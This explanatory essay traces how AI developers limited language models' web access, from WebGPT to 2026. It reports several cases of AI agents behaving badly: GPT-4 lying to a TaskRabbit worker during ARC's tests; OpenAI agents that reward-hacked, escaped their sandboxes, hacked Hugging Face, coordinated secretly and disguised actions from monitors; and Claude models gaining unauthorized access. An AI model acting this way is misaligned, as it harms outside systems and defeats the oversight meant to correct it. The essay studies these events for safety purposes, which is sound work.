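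Application approval lets a reviewer refuse a product before the public uses it. But the joint statement does not mention web access, tools or models that act without supervision, so it gives a reviewer no particular reason to refuse an application on those grounds. A rule against spam might apply to a bot that flooded a forum, as GPT-4chan did, if the bot ran on a rented model, but it would not apply to natbot filling in a restaurant booking. A programmer trying out natbot at home might not need approval, since the statement recommends it only before an application goes into production.

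The companies involved knew that models could use the web. OpenAI had published WebGPT's burden-of-proof principle less than six months earlier, and AI21 had described its MRKL system the month before. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft endorsed the recommendations, also without mentioning web access. The three companies that wrote them called them preliminary and expected them to change significantly.

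OpenAI had also come to distrust predictions about misuse. In *language model safety and misuse*, the company reported that misuse of its API often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. This is a fair objection to relying on tests written in advance, which may be designed to detect the wrong danger, but it is less persuasive when the first failure could do lasting damage.

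### The early tests of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They included a team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI does not say when ARC started work. It must have been between August 2022 and GPT-4's release in March 2023, so ARC may or may not have started before ChatGPT came out.

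ARC tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. It put the model in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. It investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs.

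In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. A browser that blocks forms would not prevent this kind of side effect if the model can message a person willing to act for it.

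ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. The team, by then a separate organization called METR, published a longer account in December 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks each. One agent used a pre-release version of GPT-4, two used the public version and one used Anthropic's Claude. All could run code, and three could also browse the web with a tool adapted from natbot. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, which included looking up a figure on Wikipedia.

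The phishing task shows how the agents failed. An agent using the public version of GPT-4 had to obtain the Harvard password of a student who had agreed to be the target. It took more than a hundred actions, but it didn't mention Harvard when it delegated the research, so the research covered a different person with the same name. The agent then wrote a plausible invitation to a university event, tailored to the wrong person's interests.

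To see what an agent would do online, the testers had to give it some way to act there, which meant granting much of the access whose danger they were measuring. Babcock and colleagues had foreseen this problem. Kinniment and colleagues dealt with it by having a person watch each run and check any action that would affect the real world. In the phishing task, the overseers redirected the agent's emails to themselves and played the student. They also replaced refusals such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, because they wanted to measure the agents' abilities rather than their willingness.

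Another outside tester gave GPT-4 web search, a tool for looking up molecules, a chemical synthesis planner and a way to check suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had asked for a laboratory address. WebGPT's developers had not reported testing their model and its tools together on dangerous tasks.

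These tests come closer to a formal check than anything in the table, but in its account OpenAI does not describe the result as a condition of release or of web access. It does not give a level of ability at which it would have kept GPT-4 offline. OpenAI also says ARC would need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, "before a reliable judgement" was possible, but it released GPT-4 before that work was done. The final model had a longer context and solved some problems better, and weaknesses in those areas had held back the earlier versions.

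The tests also came after training, whereas Nakano and colleagues wanted the burden of proof to apply during training too. Kinniment and colleagues later took a similar view, that their results did not give good assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also ran tests partway through training.

### Why developers did not require a test

The models' weakness is the best single explanation. Even Oliver Habryka, who opposed the WebGPT project, did not think GPT-3 was dangerous online. ARC's results support this in hindsight, since even GPT-4 failed at the harder tasks. But Tay and the Remoteli.io bot were weak too, and users still got both to post offensive or absurd things in public. Weakness also can't explain why so few teams stated a rule for later models, since doing so took Nakano and colleagues only a sentence.

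Developers also had no ready-made test to require. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that efforts to measure manipulation by AI systems were at an early stage and that nobody had looked specifically at language agents. Even the tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in December 2023 were a pilot, and they said they could not rule out that agents in the near future would be able to replicate themselves. A team could still have run a crude test, using a simulation like WebShop to see whether its model misused forms before giving it access to real ones. Such tests would probably have existed sooner if more people had wanted them.

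Most safety work of the period focused on the text that models produced. LaMDA's rules, Sparrow's rules and BlenderBot 3's filters all applied to replies. This was partly a response to harm that had already happened. Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", and stereotyping, which had many published examples, was labelled "observed". Nobody had a comparable record of language models damaging websites. But the WebGPT, WebShop and ReAct papers all discussed harmful actions.

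Some researchers regarded search as a safety measure. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a system might need to retrieve information and cite evidence to refute another system's lies. Komeili and colleagues counted a search engine's existing protections as an advantage of BlenderBot 2. People who expect search to make a model more truthful are unlikely to demand proof of safety before enabling it. However, this reasoning supports retrieval in general, and a model can retrieve from a stored collection, as RAG does, without a live connection. Nakano and colleagues used search to reduce false statements but still wanted stronger evidence of safety for later models.

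There is little evidence that competition weakened safety checks on web access before ChatGPT. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023 after ChatGPT had changed the market, OpenAI worried that racing between companies could lower safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure further, but OpenAI released the model without that delay. In 2022, Google was still admitting people to LaMDA in small groups, and WebGPT was a research project rather than a product. No published account from that period describes a team skipping a check on web access to beat a rival.

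The people who wrote about containment, with much more powerful machines in mind, overlapped with the people who built chatbots. Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Irving worked on both of DeepMind's 2021 safety papers, and Mia Glaese, who helped write the list of 21 risks, went on to lead the Sparrow paper. Christiano and Beth Barnes, who had suggested the WebGPT project to OpenAI, later co-wrote ARC's report on autonomous agents. Some of the people closest to these systems therefore knew the case for containment well. Christiano and Jacob Hilton had considered it and concluded that keeping models off the web would add little safety relative to its drawbacks.

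## Limits on web access from ChatGPT's release to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without web access. Users who got the chatbot to print its hidden instructions found the line "Browsing: disabled". OpenAI had built WebGPT a year earlier, but gave no reason at the launch for leaving browsing out. Over the next three years, OpenAI and its competitors gave their released models more and more freedom online. In 2026, after agents being tested broke into another company's systems, OpenAI stopped letting its most advanced models use the live web during training.

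### From reading pages to submitting forms

ChatGPT got a browser in March 2023, when OpenAI introduced plugins, add-ons that let the chatbot use outside software. The browser could send only GET requests, which ruled out transactions such as submitting a form, where more could go wrong. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that this limit reduced some safety risks without eliminating them.

The limit was close to WebGPT's, but OpenAI defended it differently. Nakano and colleagues had written about a model still in training and argued partly from its limited capabilities, while the plugin announcement described a finished product for the public. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections or send fraudulent emails. The company also counted on Bing's existing protections against unreliable and objectionable pages, as Komeili and colleagues had done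 for BlenderBot 2. It did not repeat the WebGPT paper's principle that the burden of proof for safety should rise with a model's capabilities, though it had released GPT-4 nine days earlier.

The GET limit applied only to the browser. Zapier and other companies supplied their own plugins, some of which could act for the user, for example by sending a message. In July 2023, OpenAI switched browsing off for almost three months to protect publishers, because ChatGPT sometimes reproduced the full text of a page when a user asked for it.

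Anthropic went further in October 2024 with computer use, which let its Claude models view screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. Claude could then submit forms on any site a developer let it reach. Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce this skill while its models needed only the second of its AI Safety Levels, a scale of increasingly strict safeguards, than to add it for the first time to a far more dangerous model. Starting early would let the company deal with problems before the stakes were high. Hilton had made much the same case for WebGPT in 2022. But Anthropic was stricter about training. For safety reasons, it kept Claude off the internet while the model learned the skill on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor.

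In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a browser in a similar way. It was a research preview, available in the United States to subscribers to the company's most expensive plan. Operator asked the user to confirm important steps, such as placing an order, and declined some tasks, including bank transfers. In OpenAI's tests, prompt injections worked 62% of the time on an unprotected version and 23% on the released model. A separate monitor was meant to catch attacks that got past the model. OpenAI did not say publicly what failure rate would have led it to withhold Operator.

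ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, combining Operator's browser with research tools and a command line. OpenAI launched it without ChatGPT's memory feature so that a malicious page could not use the agent to extract what ChatGPT remembered about a user. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities, the company may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. This condition concerned what the agent might help a person make, not what it might do to websites.

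### The attack on Hugging Face

By 2026, OpenAI was using sandboxes to train and test agents that could spend a long time on one task. According to its technical report on the attack, some tasks allowed no internet access, while others let agents reach web content through a centrally controlled service. On 26 May, six weeks before the attack, agents used that service to save a file on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. This is the earliest confirmed case of them writing to an outside platform.

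The attack began with a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents got out starting on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, took part. Over the following days, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

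Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to reward hacking and the agents' persistence. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many already had the answer to their task but expected the scoring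 program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task and joined in anyway. Others refused, including one that called it "clearly infrastructure hacking". The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. This concealment is a problem for any safety plan in which people or programs supervise agents by reading their records.

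METR's account is the best outside evidence about the attack, but it mostly covers 7 to 13 July and leaves out the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR states that the removals it does not mention were unimportant to its conclusions. The investigators also had so much text to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they found were often unreliable.

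Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. One of its teams noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage in early July, security staff shut down the affected service and tightened its settings, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that problem did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

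### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models did not have to escape, because an outside evaluator had left the internet connection open by mistake. Claude had been told that it had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

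Anthropic, in its early analysis, blames both the set-up and the models. The models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions there.

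Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Such tests should now run without internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before each test. They should first have the model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also check that the task can be solved. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must consider whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

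This exception comes close to a safety threshold because it makes access depend on a stated ability to intervene. But Anthropic does not specify what success rate would count as reliable, and the rule covers cybersecurity tests, not training in general. For training, the company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks and added a program that detects escape attempts. Its computing clusters already blocked outgoing traffic by default.

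### OpenAI's pause and the offline web

OpenAI said it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks during the summer on the latest models it intended to release, while it tested and strengthened its research systems. Its technical report, published on 26 August, set out new access rules. High-risk work could no longer connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, and could use only a service that supplied saved pages. Other research could fetch live pages if OpenAI approved each case. OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

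On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the live internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, along with other work in which they used tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that training resumed on 1 October.

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published its clearest statement yet about evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a risk is acceptably low, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing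 a framework for it.

OpenAI then announced on 23 October that it had removed live internet access for all frontier models in training. The models instead practise browsing and searching on a large store of saved web pages. The *World of Bits* researchers had recorded websites to make experiments repeatable, whereas OpenAI wanted to protect other people's sites. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company treats these models more strictly than its products because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

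OpenAI tested the barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company reported that these agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without its monitors noticing. They did find ways out of the simulated computers meant to confine them and hidden ways to signal to one another. OpenAI made such attacks part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself. In a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

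These rules test the barriers around a model more directly than the model itself. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out, it did not say which improvements would be enough. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed the ban on live access in training and added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. Requiring a review goes further than anything a laboratory had announced before ChatGPT, but OpenAI runs the review itself and has not published the standard a model must meet.

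The company presents the ban as its own judgement of what is responsible, not as a legal requirement. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so they largely set their own conditions for network access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both that law and the EU's AI Act, applies its risk assessments to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. The older rule in the Preparedness Framework does apply during development, because it requires safeguards as soon as a model has Critical abilities, the level above High. But in August, OpenAI wrote only that its upcoming Astra models might be Critical in cybersecurity, so the models that attacked Hugging Face had presumably not triggered that rule.

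Physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He doubted that the extra security would be worth it. OpenAI instead blocks the connections between its training clusters and the internet, which is cheaper but can fail in more ways.

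### How the predictions of 2021 and 2022 held up

Nakano and colleagues were right to worry about reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs used to produce the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings, and that training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI thought the behavior might have carried over into the cybersecurity tests. But the agents mostly looked for answers and information about the scoring, rather than planting evidence as in the WebGPT paper's example.

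An Anthropic experiment supports the link between training and this behaviour. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems, while the same model before this training and several public Claude models did not behave as badly. Another language model simulated all the results of the trained model's actions, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the trained model would do on a real network.

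Hilton was right that limits on access protect less as models improve. The OpenAI agents started with no direct internet connection, but they used OpenAI's internal systems to reach the internet and later took over part of those systems. This fits Christiano's warning about AI systems that work inside a laboratory.

But the Claude incidents support Habryka's case for severe restrictions. Those models used a connection that someone had left open or deliberately provided, so a properly sealed sandbox would probably have prevented the harm. His prediction that models would store information elsewhere also proved correct. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began when an agent left itself a note in an outside system and other agents found it. OpenAI also eventually accepted the drawbacks of restricting access, as he had urged.

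Christiano's hope that people would learn from a real case of reward hacking partly came true when OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules within weeks of the July attack. He had expected the direct damage to be close to zero, but by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI did not stop its tests after the smaller failures in May and June, which were the low-damage lessons that Christiano and Hilton had in mind. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

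Habryka and Christiano had also disagreed about whether containment could gain useful time. Nearly four years passed between their exchange and the attack, and for much of that period the available agents were poor at acting on their own, as GPT-4 had been in METR's tests. It is uncertain how much longer containment will work, since OpenAI's agents were still finding ways out of its simulated computers in the autumn of 2026. By November, OpenAI had written that it should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain its most capable models, and had extended its monitoring to every internal use of those models that involved tools.
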